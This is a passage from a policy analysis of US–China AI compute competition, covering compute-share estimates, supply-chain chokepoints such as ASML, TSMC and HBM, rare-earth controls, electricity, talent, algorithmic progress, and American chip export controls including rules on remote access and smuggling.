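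Legal authority is weaker than control, as the paper acknowledges. The host country and the operator's home country can both claim authority over the same building, and the outcome depends on treaties, enforcement and whether the company cooperates. The host has the advantage in physical matters, since it can inspect the site, tax it or disconnect it from the grid. As with "sovereign" clouds, it has much less control over the service itself or the supply of new chips. An American rule of November 2026 requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. A Malaysian operator that wants new Nvidia chips now has to consider American policy when choosing its customers.

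Hosting still has some value, because it keeps local users' data closer and gives a government that can close a site some bargaining power. But a country in the Compute North may have little control over the machines that qualify it for that group.

### From 5 to 1 to 16 to 1

In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) compiled a dataset of large AI machines and added up the computing performance in each country. They put the United States' share of AI supercomputing at 75 per cent and China's at 15 per cent, figures that IAPS and many others repeat. Epoch AI gives the same shares for May 2025. The Federal Reserve (2026), which reused Epoch's data, warns that the Chinese figures include only verified systems and are lower bounds. The 5 to 1 ratio therefore covers only the large machines that researchers knew about in spring 2025, counted by location, and the true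 ratio may have been lower.

80,000 Hours says in late 2026 that the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) attributes the number to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, and describes it as an advantage in training compute. The institute used it to calculate that Chinese models would be 13 months behind if compute alone determined the gap. 80,000 Hours also cites the institute and gives the 13-month figure, so it probably took the 16 from there and dropped the word "training".

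Epoch's import data give a ratio between these two, about 7 to 1, with America's share at 72 per cent and China's at 10. Dan Wang uses the same multiple in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. The American share is slightly lower than in the 2025 dataset, so the ratio rises only because China's share falls from 15 to about 10 per cent. China's share is so small that an error of two points either way moves the ratio between 6 and 9. Part of the change is real, since America's share of new compute rose from 60–63 per cent a year in 2022–2024 to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to the investment newsletter Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*. Part comes from replacing a list of known machines with trade records. The remaining difference between 7 and 16 to 1 probably comes from counting training compute instead of all chips.

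| Ratio, US to China | What it counts | Assigned by | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 1 | Performance of known large AI machines | Location | Spring 2025 |
| 7 to 1 | AI compute supplied since 2022 | Location | To mid-2026 |
| 16 to 1 | Training compute | Developer | 2026 |
| 50 to 1 | New AI compute produced | Supplier | 2026 |

The first and third figures measure different quantities, so comparing them does not show that the American lead has tripled. The last figure, also from 80,000 Hours, counts Nvidia's chips as American, although TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan.

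The Chinese figures are the largest source of error in all these ratios. Epoch estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports an official Chinese total of 788 exaFLOPS for June 2025, which equals only about 800,000 H100s. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up purchases, smuggling, domestic production and rented machines and reached 2.8 million, a figure it describes as accurate only to within a factor of ten.

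A second ChinaTalk article started from the work that Chinese AI systems do and reached almost the same total. It estimated that this work needs about 558,000 H100-equivalents and assumed that only 20 per cent of China's chips are running at any moment. The article treats anything from 10 to 30 per cent as plausible, which would put the total between 1.9 and 5.6 million, so the agreement between the two articles is weaker support than it looks.

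### Companies beside countries

Five American companies hold 71 per cent of the world's AI compute, an average of about 14 per cent each. That average is higher than Epoch AI's estimate of 10 per cent for the whole of China, though the two estimates differ in date and method. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

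Anthropic and OpenAI own very little of the compute they use. Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google, and OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Epoch assigns the rented chips to the cloud companies, so a table of owners makes two of the leading developers appear to have almost no compute. It also overstates Google's strength in frontier AI, because Google divides its chips among its own models, advertising, search and outside customers, including Anthropic, a direct competitor. Of the leading specialist developers, only xAI, now part of SpaceX, owned most of the chips it used.

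A national share treats all these companies' compute as a single pool. It is a reasonable measure of how much AI work an economy can do, but a much weaker guide to who will build the best model, since that depends on how much compute one developer can use on one project.

### Composite measures

Some rankings combine compute with other indicators, so the result depends on which indicators the compiler includes. La Nación's *Estados Unidos concentra la mayor cantidad de centros de datos* reports figures from Stanford's AI Index for 2026 that could put either the United States or China first. China has 74 per cent of the world's AI patents and the United States 12 per cent, but American patents receive 52 per cent of later citations and Chinese patents 30 per cent. The United States produced 50 notable models in 2025 and China 30. The United States also has 5,427 data centres to China's 449,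 but this count gives a small server building the same weight as Colossus 2.

Rankings can also mix existing machines with planned ones. TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* gives the United States 39.7 million H100-equivalents, the United Arab Emirates 23.1 million and China 400,000. The first two figures add up to about four times the world's stock at the start of 2026, so the list must include a lot of unbuilt capacity.

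In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) propose a measure of a country's AI power modelled on air power, where both the number of aircraft and their generation matter. It combines the country's total compute in zettaFLOPS (10²¹ operations per second) with three counts of its frontier models, covering the current generation, the last three generations and all generations. They measure sovereignty separately, as the share of the compute and the share of the models that come from the country's own sources.

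Keeping the four numbers separate is an improvement on most indices because it avoids having to weight patents against data centres. The separate sovereign share also shows dependence on foreigners, which a total would hide. But Clancy and Naugle call the measures notional and don't calculate them for any country, and doing so would be difficult. The world's 15 million H100-equivalents come to about 30 zettaFLOPS in 8-bit arithmetic and 15 in 16-bit, so two countries with identical chips could report figures that differ twofold if they used different formats. The model counts need a rule for where one generation ends, and they give the best model in the world the same weight as the weakest that qualifies. Calculating the sovereign share requires deciding whether a data centre in Germany that Microsoft runs counts as German.

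### Gross and net resources

In *The Power of Nations* (2018), the political scientist Michael Beckley criticises gross indicators of power, such as GDP or military spending, for counting everything a country has. Net resources are what remains after subtracting what the country uses to produce its wealth and weapons, support its population, keep order and defend its territory. Nineteenth-century China had one of the largest economies in the world but lost repeatedly to smaller, richer powers, because most of its output went on feeding its people. Beckley roughly estimates net resources by multiplying GDP by GDP per head, and finds that the result predicts the winners of past wars and disputes better than gross indicators do.

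Not all compute can be used to train a frontier model, because some chips are still in crates or waiting for electricity and others are too slow or too scattered. ChinaTalk excludes the slow and scattered chips when it estimates China's usable compute. It finds that machines rented abroad make up a fifth of all Chinese compute but a third of the compute usable for frontier training. If every rented chip is usable, these shares imply that only about three-fifths of China's total compute can be used for frontier training.

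Much of the American compute is also already committed. Meta and Google use many of their chips to choose advertisements and recommend content, and the cloud companies have sold much of their capacity under contract. Moving those chips to a new project would mean giving up revenue or breaking contracts. Nobody has published comparable net figures for both countries, so it remains unclear whether the American lead in spare compute is larger or smaller than 7 to 1. The American government has even less compute available, because private companies own nearly all of the country's AI chips and the government would have to buy, borrow or requisition them.

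## Which input limits everyone else: chips, energy, talent or algorithms

A country with seven times as many AI chips as its rival gains little from them if both are short of electricity, or if the rival has spare chips but too few researchers. To judge what a holder of AI resources can do to others, an analyst first has to identify the input that others lack and cannot quickly replace.

### Testing for a chokepoint

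Five questions help to establish whether an input is a chokepoint:

1. How many suppliers are there, and how large is the biggest?
2. How close are the substitutes in quality and price?
3. How long would it take to replace a lost supplier?
4. How much can buyers stockpile?
5. How much output would buyers lose if supply stopped for a year?

A rough formula for the yearly loss draws on the other answers:

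lost output ≈ d × (1 − s) × (12 − m) / 12

Here d is the share of production that depends on the supplier, s is the share of the missing supply that others can provide, and m is the number of months that stocks would last. Suppose a company makes half the world's supply of a memory chip, its competitors can replace a fifth of the missing supply, and buyers hold two months of stock. Then the loss is 0.5 × 0.8 × 10/12, or about a third of the year's output.

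The formula suits inputs that production uses up. Machines are different, because a factory that can't buy new ones still has its old ones.

### The chip supply chain

Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. ASML is the only company that makes the most advanced kind, which uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. If ASML delivered no machines for a year, chipmakers would keep using the ones they own and lose mainly their planned expansion. Losing servicing would affect production sooner. According to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), China has stockpiled enough older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines for about three years of expansion, but without servicing, its yields (the share of chips that work) would degrade within 12 to 18 months.

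Replacing ASML would take much longer. The company took about two decades to bring EUV from research to mass production. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips.

TSMC, which manufactures chips that other companies design, had 72.5 per cent of the world market for contract chipmaking in the second quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9 per cent and China's SMIC 5.4. These figures include older kinds of chip, and TSMC's share of the most advanced ones is closer to the 90 per cent that IAPS cites. Its competitors are closer to it in technology than in volume. Intel and Samsung both sold devices made with a 2-nanometre process, the newest generation, before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May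 2026* (2026). But those devices were laptop and phone processors. An AI company that wanted to switch would have to redesign its chip for the new factory, and might not get good yields because the chip is much larger. Building a new factory also takes years. TSMC broke ground on its first one in Arizona in 2021 and began volume production there in late 2024.

An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory placed beside the processor to feed it data quickly. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) gives rounded estimates of HBM revenue shares in the second quarter of 2026: 50 per cent for SK hynix, 33 for Samsung and 18 for Micron. Samsung may already have overtaken SK hynix in the third quarter, according to a estimate by the brokerage Bernstein reported in Kwon's *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (2026), though Bernstein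 worked it out from regional export statistics. Such a quick change suggests that neither company could dictate terms to buyers for long. Buyers would find it harder to avoid both companies, and because both are South Korean, the South Korean government has authority over suppliers with more than four-fifths of HBM revenue.

Nvidia's position in chip design looks weaker than its fame suggests. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts Nvidia's share of new AI computing capacity shipped in the last quarter of 2025 at 65.5 per cent, measured in H100-equivalents, and the share of Google's own chips at about 22 per cent. IAPS's figure for Nvidia is 80 to 95 per cent, but it covers only chips sold to other companies, and Google had mostly kept its chips for itself. Epoch AI estimates that Google held more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of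 its own chips. A customer can therefore replace Nvidia if it rewrites its software, but TSMC makes Google's chips as well as Nvidia's.

The last step is installing the chips. Epoch AI estimates that sellers had delivered about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and that 16 million were running. The difference comes from an assumed one-quarter delay between sale and use, so it only illustrates the backlog.

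The table applies the test to each step except installation. The times and losses are rough judgements.

| Step | Main suppliers | Closest substitute | Time to replace | Loss if the largest supplier stopped for a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML, alone in EUV | DUV machines, at higher cost | A decade or more | Expansion at first, then falling yields |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Samsung and Intel | Three to four years | Nearly all new AI chips outside China |
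| Memory | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | One another | One to three years | Perhaps a third of new AI chips |
| Design | Nvidia, Google | Google, AMD, Amazon | One to two years | Up to two-thirds, less whatever TSMC makes for others instead |

When a country can no longer buy finished chips, its loss depends on how fast it had been adding them. If its compute had been growing 2.6-fold a year, like the world's, a year without new chips would leave it with about 40 per cent of the compute it had expected.

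### Owning a chokepoint and commanding it

ASML is Dutch, but the United States has strongly influenced where it sells its machines. In 2019 the Dutch government, under heavy American pressure, blocked the company's first sale of an EUV machine to China at the last minute. Chinese chipmakers bought DUV machines instead, more than $13 billion worth between 2024 and early 2026, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). They made advanced chips on this older equipment by exposing each wafer several times, at higher cost and with more waste.

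*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how a state can come to control companies in other countries. Economic networks tend to concentrate on a few hubs, because newcomers link to whoever is already well connected and because the firms at the centre learn more than the rest. Companies build these hubs to save money, but a state with legal authority over a hub can use it to read the information that passes through (the "panopticon effect") or to cut others off (the "chokepoint effect").

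Besides authority over the hub, the state needs laws and agencies that let it use the hub against others. Farrell and Newman test this on two networks. In financial messaging, the United States and its allies could require SWIFT, the service banks use to send payment instructions, to hand over data and exclude countries. On the internet, the United States could get data from American companies but had no domestic institutions for cutting other states off.

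ASML's chipmaking machines contain American technology, including light sources from a subsidiary in San Diego, and the United States claims authority under its export law over foreign goods made with such technology. The Commerce Department has the staff and licensing system to enforce that claim. The Netherlands has more direct authority over ASML but has mostly used it at Washington's request.

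Liberal theorists such as Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye expected rival hubs to appear and these imbalances to shrink. Farrell and Newman reply that hubs are self-reinforcing in the short to medium term. Keohane and Nye could still be right in the long term.

The dispute over the MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, shows the limits of American influence. Washington cannot simply order the Dutch to match its restrictions, so the bill would give the Netherlands, Japan and other toolmaking countries 150 days to do so. After that, the Commerce Department could extend American jurisdiction to their machines. The bill would also end the servicing of machines already in China. The Dutch government formally rejected it in November. ASML earned 33 per cent of its 2025 revenue in China and could lose up to $9 billion in sales. IO+ reports that China has also issued decrees under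 which it could severely punish foreign firms that drop contracts to comply with another country's sanctions, so ASML might be unable to obey both governments.

### China's counter-chokepoint

China can apply similar pressure through minerals. It does about 91 per cent of the world's refining of rare earths, a group of 17 metals, and 60 per cent of the mining, according to International Energy Agency figures in Fitzgerald (2026), *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*. It also makes 94 per cent of permanent magnets, which are used in motors, hard drives and lithography machines. Rare earth ores are widespread, but the plants and experience needed to refine them cheaply are scarce. Gallium, a metal used in power electronics and some chips, is similar, and Van de Graaf reports that data centres could account for more than a tenth of world demand for it by 2030.

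In December 2024, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, shortly after Washington tightened its chip controls. In April 2025, it required licences for seven rare earths. Ford soon had to halt production at its Explorer plant in Chicago because it lacked magnets, according to Antena 3's *China produce 94% din magneții permanenți ai lumii*. In October, China extended its controls to foreign-made goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths, a method similar to the American chip rules.

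These controls produced a concession. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Busan at the end of that month, China suspended its October controls for a year, and the United States suspended a new rule that would have extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies. Under the relational definition, this is better evidence of power than any market share, because one government changed a policy that the other opposed. But tariffs were part of the same bargain, so the mineral controls may not fully explain the concession.

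The truce is close to lapsing. On 9 November 2026, China extended its suspension of the October rare-earth controls only until 10 January 2027. The ban on gallium, germanium and antimony remains suspended until 27 January, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), but China still requires licences and forbids exports for American military use. Fakti's *New US Tariffs Threaten Truce with China* (2026) reports that Washington has since proposed 20 per cent tariffs on a large share of Chinese goods, which could rise to 40 per cent if talks fail. Trump and Xi are due to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December. China has also announced licensing for certain walking robots and their components from 29 December, according to *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026).

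How long China's advantage lasts depends on how fast others build refineries. American firms exposed to the tariffs of 2018–19 took three years on average to find a new Asian supplier, according to research described in Mint's *While US-China agreement offers trade relief* (2026). That study covered ordinary imports, and building a refinery probably takes longer. Some buyers are already leaving. China exported a record 41,892 tonnes of magnets in the first eight months of 2026, but *US-China-Handelsfrieden* (2026) puts the American share at 9.6 per cent, the lowest in the series. Magnets are easy to store, though, so part of that fall could come from earlier stockpiling.

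### Electricity

The United States is short of electricity in the places where companies want to build data centers. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, including northern Virginia, sought generating capacity for 2027–28 at a December 2025 auction and fell 6.6 gigawatts short of its reliability target. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory finds that recently completed power plants typically waited about five years after asking for a grid connection.

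American generating capacity is still growing, though. The US Energy Information Administration said early in 2026 that developers planned to add 86 gigawatts that year, up from 53 in 2025. China added about 540 gigawatts in 2025, and its electricity industry association expected more than 400 in 2026.

Those totals overstate China's new supply, because most of the new plants are solar or wind farms that produce well below their rated capacity on average. Consumption is a fairer comparison. China's electricity use rose by about 5 per cent in 2025, equivalent to more than 55 gigawatts running all year. An H100 needs 0.7 kilowatts, or about 1.4 with cooling and other overheads, so the world's 16 million working H100-equivalents would draw roughly 22 gigawatts. China's grid absorbs more than twice that in new demand each year, so electricity is unlikely to hold Chinese AI back.

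The United States seems to have enough generating capacity, but not always where and when companies need it. It plans to add 86 gigawatts in a year, yet a company that wants one gigawatt next to an existing substation may wait years for the lines and transformers. Ireland had a similar problem on a smaller scale. Data centres use more than a fifth of its electricity, and in 2022 its grid operator froze new projects except those that could generate their own power.

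### Researchers

MacroPolo's *Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2024) used papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, to trace where roughly the top fifth of researchers had earned their first degrees and where they worked.

| Country | First degree, 2019 | First degree, 2022 | Workplace, 2019 | Workplace, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 29% | 47% | 11% | 28% |
| United States | 20% | 18% | 59% | 42% |

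The United States still employed the largest group of AI researchers in 2022, but it depended on people trained elsewhere, and China was keeping more of its graduates. These figures are four years old, and conference papers are an imperfect guide to talent because leading companies now publish less of their best work.

Later evidence suggests that the change came mostly from new graduates staying in China, and that few established researchers went home. Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang of the Carnegie Endowment found that 87 of 100 top Chinese researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at American institutions in 2025. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution found that more than half of the researchers named on DeepSeek's papers had never studied or worked outside China.

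Talent is a poor chokepoint, even though training a good researcher takes a decade or more. Thousands of employers and universities supply it, and nobody can stockpile it. A government can refuse visas or make it hard for researchers to leave, but refusing visas sends skilled people to a competitor. Compute may be the strongest hold over researchers, since they tend to go where they can run large experiments.

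### Algorithms

Better algorithms and training methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Estimates of the yearly reduction range from threefold to sixtyfold, largely because they measure different things.

Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, used results from 2012 to 2023 on how well models predict text. They found that the compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold drop each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, uses test results from more recent models and estimates a drop of about sixfold a year. This estimate includes improvements in post-training and data that make a model more useful without much improving its prediction of text.

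The highest estimates, 16 to 60-fold a year, come from Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which presents them as rough. Scher looked for the model that reached each level of ability with the least training compute, and tracked how quickly that minimum fell. Many of these models were trained on the outputs of stronger ones, and the calculation leaves out the stronger models' compute. His figures therefore measure how fast a follower can catch up with an existing leader, and are only weak evidence of how fast the leader advances.

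The choice of estimate matters a great deal. If a follower keeps its compute constant and learns each new method immediately, the time it needs to match the leader's present model is

years = log(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute) ÷ log(yearly gain)

With one-seventh of the leader's compute, a follower needs about 21 months at threefold, 13 at sixfold, eight at 16-fold and six at 60-fold.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) retrained small models with individual improvements removed and could explain only a small part of the gains that earlier work had found. Most of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, whose advantage grows with compute. A developer with few chips therefore gains less from the same improvement, so a single yearly rate of algorithmic progress for all developers is misleading.

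### Why the shortage moves

Chips, memory, packaging and power have to arrive together, so the scarcest of them sets the total:

working compute = the smallest of (processors, memory, packaging, powered sites)

If there is enough packaging capacity for 100 units of compute, enough memory for 110 and enough powered sites for 130, a 50 per cent increase in packaging capacity raises total compute by only 10 per cent, because there is only enough memory for 110 units.

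In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90 per cent of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and of CoWoS, the packaging that joins processor and memory, according to Epoch AI. They used only about 12 per cent of advanced logic production, so they could take more of it from makers of phones and laptops, but almost no spare packaging or memory was left. By April 2026 packaging was still short, and the shortage had spread to 3-nanometre wafers, production equipment and the boards beneath the chips, according to TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026). The wafers were short partly because Nvidia's newest processors use the 3-nanometre process, which phone makers also want.

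Suppliers respond slowly to shortages. TSMC (2026) reported capital spending of $40.9 billion for 2025 and has since raised it above $50 billion a year, but much of that money goes to factories that will open years later. Meanwhile, capacity can leave the AI market, as when SK hynix had trouble getting its newest memory approved in 2026 and moved some production to ordinary memory. A claim that an input is "the bottleneck" therefore needs a date. A government that spends five years breaking a rival's hold on packaging may find that the rival's strength now comes from a different input.

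### The cases for chips, energy and ideas

Elly Rostoum makes the case for chips in an article for CEPA, a Washington think tank. She writes that demand for AI compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, much faster than efficiency has improved, and that every stage of production is short of capacity. In her view, letting a country buy hundreds of thousands of advanced chips is closer to an agreement on military bases than to an ordinary export licence. When Washington considered selling 500,000 chips a year to the United Arab Emirates, officials discussed where the chips would be, who would run them and what obligations would come with them. The best reply is that a shortage caused by fast-growing demand can end as quickly as it began if factories catch up or demand growth slows, and sellers would then be less able to impose terms.

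*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) argues that energy is the limiting input. Companies can install chips much faster than utilities can build substations, and large training runs need thousands of chips working in step, which makes them hard to move to wherever there is spare power. Racks of AI chips now often exceed the 20 to 30 kilowatts that air can cool, so sites may need liquid cooling and sometimes a water permit. But electricity is cheap relative to chips. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, powering an H100 and its share of the building costs about $1,000 a year, while the chip cost around $30,000 new. Developers can pay double for power, install gas turbines or build abroad, and several have done so.

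People who think algorithms matter most can point to the transformer, which took no unusual amount of compute to invent and made every chip more useful. If the higher estimates of efficiency gains are right, a good research group can make up for a severe shortage of hardware in a year. The objection is that researchers need chips to run the experiments that lead to new methods. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, uses data from four AI developers to estimate how far researchers can replace compute. One version of the model suggests that they can replace it fairly easily, but a version that accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments suggests that they can hardly replace it at all. Both results are weak evidence because the data cover so few companies.

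An input's scarcity matters less to the balance of power than whether someone else can withhold it. The American shortage of grid connections slows American companies, but no foreign government can make it worse by refusing to sell. Algorithmic ideas are valuable everywhere, but they are hard to withhold because departing staff take them along and researchers publish them. Advanced chips come from a few companies that a few governments can influence, and no country can yet make the best ones alone. Chips are therefore the most likely means by which one state could hold back another's AI, if it can keep them from reaching that country.

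## How well a rival can be denied chips: the American controls on China

The American controls on chip exports to China, in force since October 2022, are the main real-world test of whether a holder of compute can exclude a determined rival. China still has 2.8 million H100-equivalents by ChinaTalk's rough count, and Epoch AI finds that China's best models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. It is harder to establish how large that gap would be if China could buy chips freely, or could get no American chips at all.

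### Four years of rules and responses

The first rules set limits that Nvidia could design around. Its H800, made for China, calculated as fast as the banned H100 but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, the RAND researcher Lennart Heim says the redesigned chips were just as effective, and that the Commerce Department took a year to correct the mistake, in October 2023. DeepSeek had reportedly bought 20,000 of the older A100 chips before the rules tightened, and may also have bought some H800s.

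In December 2024 the United States also banned sales of high-bandwidth memory to China. Heim expects the ban to hinder running finished models more than training new ones, which usually needs less memory. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set limits for countries worldwide by tier, but the government never enforced it and has now rescinded it.

Around the start of 2026 Washington relaxed the controls and approved sales to China of the H200, which is less advanced than Nvidia's best chips. China in effect blocked the imports to make its companies use domestic chips, so part of its chip shortage is self-imposed. Hindustan Times reports that large numbers of H200s are nevertheless waiting in Hong Kong. Chinese companies still bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards in 2026 to use for AI, according to 80,000 Hours. Nvidia sells these cards for gaming and design, and they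 fall just under the American limits, as the H800 once did.

### The rule of 16 November 2026

For four years Chinese companies could legally rent chips abroad that they were not allowed to buy. The Commerce Department had advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggested that Washington might have left this gap open on purpose, because it let American officials see what Chinese companies were doing, kept business for American cloud companies and allowed Washington to threaten to close it later.

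The new rule closes much of the gap. According to National Law Review (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its advanced chips are going to a data centre that gives certain foreign companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP). These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or other countries on an American list. Data centres that share workloads count as one. The rule also covers chips already installed, and data centres that were serving such companies before it came out have 90 days to get a licence.

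Suppliers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the end user is an American company and the supplier files monthly reports.

TPP combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,800 gives about 760 chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats TechCrunch's rounder figure of 750 and applies it to both the H100 and the H200. The H200 calculates at the same speed but has more memory, so a company renting 750 H200s can serve more users than with 750 H100s without passing the limit.

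Developers commonly train models with 16-bit numbers, which an H100 processes at about 989 trillion operations per second, half its speed with 8-bit numbers. At 40 per cent of that 16-bit speed, 750 H100s perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days. They would need nearly eight months to train a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens. DeepSeek said that the final training run of its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which would take a cluster of 750 chips about five months. The same cluster would need 33 years to complete a run that occupies 100,000 H100s for 90 days.

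The cluster is much more useful for running models than for training them. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fits on two servers with eight H100s each, so 750 chips could run more than 40 copies, each answering many users at once. The limit rules out training a frontier model from scratch but allows experiments, smaller models and a modest online service.

The rule covers only data centres outside the United States. The Carnegie Endowment notes that the Commerce Department has few tools to restrict remote access to data centres inside the country, because selling chips to a company operating there is not an export. The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale writes that the department had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. The House passed such a bill but the Senate has not, so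 an affected company may have grounds to challenge the rule.

### Renting and smuggling

The Institute for Progress estimates that machines rented abroad provide nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggled chips a further fifth, according to Hindustan Times. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts smuggling higher, with a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total. Indictments and investigative reporting provide evidence for nearly 300,000 of these, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling. Epoch's total may exclude rented machines, which would explain part of the difference. Excluding them would raise the institute's figure for smuggled chips from a fifth to about 26 per cent.

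China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with smuggling. After Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring export permits, and Chinese server imports from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent, according to 80,000 Hours. Pressure on a transit country evidently works, though some of the trade may have moved to other routes.

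Renting and smuggling can be hard to tell apart from outside, as the investigation of Megaspeed shows. The Singapore-based company rents Chinese customers computing power in South-East Asian data centres, and American authorities suspect it of also diverting Nvidia chips to China. According to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month, and the Justice Department later took over the criminal inquiry. Singapore has investigated possible false declarations about servers that went to Malaysia and may have travelled on from there. These remain allegations, and the American departments speak only of criminal conduct that "may have occurred".

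The case also shows that enforcement can be politically damaging. In November 2026 the Treasury Secretary said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict chip exports to Megaspeed, and President Trump suggested that the Commerce Secretary might have delayed to avoid a crisis with China. Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before the new rule, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed.

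On 30 November Nvidia announced that it had deployed technology to track the location of its chips. That should make smuggling harder, but it does not stop renting, because a rented chip is where its owner said it would be. An enforcer also needs to know who is using the chip, so the November rule requires suppliers to check who owns a data centre's customers.

### What a 16-fold advantage is worth

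ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes a model the Institute for Progress used to estimate how many months the American advantage in compute puts Chinese developers behind. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on how AI capability has risen with compute in the past, this gap should put the Chinese about 13 months behind. The institute estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months, an effect that 80,000 Hours compares to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

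These figures fit a rule in which every doubling of the ratio adds the same amount of time:

lead in months ≈ 3.25 × log₂(compute ratio)

Sixteen is four doublings, which gives 13 months. A fourfold gain from distillation cancels two of them and leaves 6.5.

The calculation assumes that AI models' ability will keep rising with compute as it has so far, and that both sides use their compute equally well. Chinese developers are known for doing more with fewer chips, but ChinaTalk doubts that this gives them an edge, because American companies adopt their methods and can run more experiments of their own.

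The institute's estimate of the value of distillation is its least certain, because it had little evidence for calibration beyond experiments such as those DeepSeek did with R1. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes one such experiment, in which DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its strongest model and raised the small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent. Converting a gain like that into months of progress at the frontier requires a large extrapolation.

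The model's final figure of 6.5 months is close to the seven months that Epoch AI measures. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft likewise estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation. But Epoch AI dates AI models by their public release, and American companies often use their best ones internally for months first. ChinaTalk therefore adds two months to the American lead, and the model would have to account for those months too.

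The compute ratio is uncertain too. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage at about 9 to 1, and Epoch AI's import data give about 7 to 1, though neither figure covers the leading developers alone. The table applies the rule to each ratio and keeps distillation at 6.5 months. The last row removes the roughly 45 per cent of China's compute that is rented or smuggled.

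| Compute ratio | Lead from compute alone | Lead after distillation |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 1 | 9 months | 3 months |
| 9 to 1 | 10 months | 4 months |
| 16 to 1 | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| 29 to 1 | 16 months | 9 months |

By this rule, closing both channels completely would add less than three months to the lead. That estimate may be too low, because rented machines make up a larger share of the compute China can use for frontier training. The Council on Foreign Relations, however, argues that cutting China off from American chips, models and chipmaking tools would create a lead of years. Even without distillation, a two-year lead would require a ratio of about 170 to 1. That could happen only if American compute kept growing fast while China failed to make many chips of its own.

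### Huawei, SMIC and memory

China's own chip output is still very small by American standards. In a text published by the Hudson Institute, David Feith cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, about 1 to 2 per cent of the American total of 6.89 million. Epoch AI similarly puts Huawei's output at less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, which is itself only part of the American total.

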